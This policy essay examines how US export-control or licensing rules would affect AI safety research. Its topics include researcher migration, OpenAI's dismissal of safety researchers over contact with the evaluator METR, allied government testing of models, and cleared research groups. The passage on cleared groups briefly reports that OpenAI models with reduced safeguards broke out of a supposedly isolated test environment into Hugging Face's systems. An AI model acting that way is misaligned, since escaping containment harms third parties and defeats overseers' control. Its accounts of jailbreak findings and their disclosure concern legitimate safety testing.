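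Matt Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, helped to trace 100 top Chinese AI researchers who worked at American universities or companies in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still doing research in the United States, according to an article reposted by Low (2025). Those 87 had stayed through most of the China Initiative and the pandemic, when the United States and China restricted travel between the two countries.

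This is strong evidence against the prediction that restrictions will quickly drive out foreign experts, though it leaves out people who never came. The 87 also had fewer good alternatives than they would have today. Five or ten years ago, researchers could do little frontier AI work in China, but Chinese companies now train models close to the best American ones, as the Carnegie Endowment points out. China also recruits abroad through programmes such as Qiming, which Just Security says has approached leading researchers with no ties to the country.

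The results on publications suggest that a policy can do harm even if nobody leaves the country. A scientist who stays in California but drops a Chinese co-author is still part of the American workforce, but the research they would have done together doesn't happen.

A deemed-export rule could affect researchers less than the China Initiative did, or more. Prosecutors in the China Initiative pursued American citizens as well as foreigners, and some scientists risked prison over paperwork. A licensing rule exempts citizens and green-card holders, and most cases would require only filing a form and waiting. But the China Initiative left nearly all Chinese researchers free to do their jobs, while a licensing rule could stop someone from doing a particular job until officials approve it. The June order did that to everyone it covered at once. The studies are therefore more useful for showing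 that fear can change how people collaborate than for predicting how many AI safety researchers the field would lose under a licensing rule.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Companies can also limit contact between safety researchers and outside evaluators without any export rule. In October 2026, CBS News reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who the company said had broken its protocols (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

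The three researchers disputed the company's account. In a public letter, they warned that the sudden dismissals could unsettle the remaining staff and make them less willing to speak frankly about safety, according to the Thai news site RYT9. Balesni wrote on X that he believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The Associated Press reported, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), that Korbak attributed his dismissal to how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job.

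OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company said an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust. According to RYT9, OpenAI said the breach involved matters that the researchers' letter left out, but gave no details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the three researchers mishandled information that deserved protection or were dismissed for being too open with an evaluator.

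Whoever is right, the dismissals would make other employees more careful about what they tell METR. Under an export rule, they would risk government penalties as well as their jobs. An executive who wanted to keep bad news from an evaluator could also claim that the law required it, and outsiders would find that claim hard to check if the evaluator had even one foreign employee.

### Tests by allied governments

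Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its release. thezvi reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the institute demonstrated a substantial jailbreak and was making progress towards a universal one. If so, a foreign government's researchers came closest to finding the kind of failure that most worried American officials.

The June letter covered Britain along with every other country, and the organisations that Commerce approved on 26 June were all American. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to let the British institute check whether the repaired safeguards still had the weakness the institute had been working on. Nobody had accused Britain of anything, but the order restricted one of the testers most likely to find the next flaw.

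Helen Toner, executive director of CSET and a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the administration's purpose. She said it kept foreign governments from using the models just when allies were supposed to be using them for cyber defence. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models when the order arrived.

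Cooperation between the two governments' institutes survived. In July, after Commerce lifted the order, the British institute and CAISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The American models ran without their safeguards, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, so the joint work included sensitive tests of American products. But the restrictions lasted only 18 days. Under a permanent rule, British testers would need a standing exemption or a new licence for each model, and a developer in a hurry to release might not wait for the licence.

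### Allies that expect to lose access

Allied governments took the order as a warning about depending on American companies. The State of AI cites a Korea Times report that governments and businesses renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", meaning less reliance on systems that another country can switch off. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, argued that Washington had shown it could use access to AI as a foreign policy tool, with immediate effect and no real recourse for those affected.

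Few countries can build their own replacements. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced models, and the cost of training one multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At the lower rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would have a successor that costs $8 billion in three years. They therefore recommend that other countries combine protections such as negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional projects and open-weight models run on their own computers.

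A move towards open-weight models would give allied researchers more freedom to work, but on models that were several months out of date. Scientists in any country can study an open-weight model without asking its developer for permission, and no government can take away their copies. However, their findings may not apply to the newest closed models, which have different safeguards and more dangerous abilities.

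The two leading countries in AI, China and the United States, could also both restrict reports of the same flaw. If China's rule on software flaws covers AI models, a tester in Beijing who finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude and Kimi would be allowed to tell Anthropic, which makes Claude, but no other foreigners. Under an American licensing rule with no exemption for reports to makers, a tester in San Francisco who finds the same jailbreak might need permission to tell Moonshot, which makes Kimi. Americans would benefit from Moonshot getting that warning, because criminals can use Kimi against American networks too.

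### The case for a smaller, cleared community

Supporters of control can answer that good research doesn't require everyone to take part. The United States has designed and maintained nuclear weapons for eight decades with a workforce that holds security clearances, and secrecy has not prevented these scientists from criticising one another. The government founded a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and scientists at each laboratory review the other's work. They still assess every year whether the weapons would work, although the country has not exploded one since 1992.

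Clearance can also make people more open within the group. Testers who trust everyone in the group can share a complete procedure, whereas a published evaluation has to leave out the most dangerous steps. That would be valuable for tests on biological weapons, where there are few experts and the answers could help an attacker even without an AI model. Clearance might also make the tests safer. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame human failures, including poor isolation of the test. A small group with strict procedures might have avoided those failures, although clearance alone doesn't give people the skills to isolate a test environment.

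The history of nuclear research gives less support for selecting people by nationality. Many of the leading scientists at wartime Los Alamos were immigrants, and a British team worked there. One of its members, Klaus Fuchs, was a German-born British citizen who had passed security checks and gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. But American citizens at the laboratory also spied for the Soviets. In 1946 Congress cut off nearly all nuclear cooperation with Britain, an ally. This did not keep the bomb from the British, who repeated expensive work, tested their own bomb in 1952, and regained close cooperation with the Americans in 1958.

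Discoveries by cleared researchers can also do the public no good if they stay secret. At GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, James Ellis and Clifford Cocks worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics published them. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, so the systems that protect online shopping and banking were built on the academics' published work.

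Nuclear weapons also have a single owner, and the public never handles them, so the people who maintain them can find most of the faults. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models and find failures that no laboratory thought to test for. A cleared group would still need their reports. The group could accept a jailbreak from a student in Toronto, but under a deemed-export rule it might need a licence to discuss the details with her. A tester who gets no answer may post the technique online.
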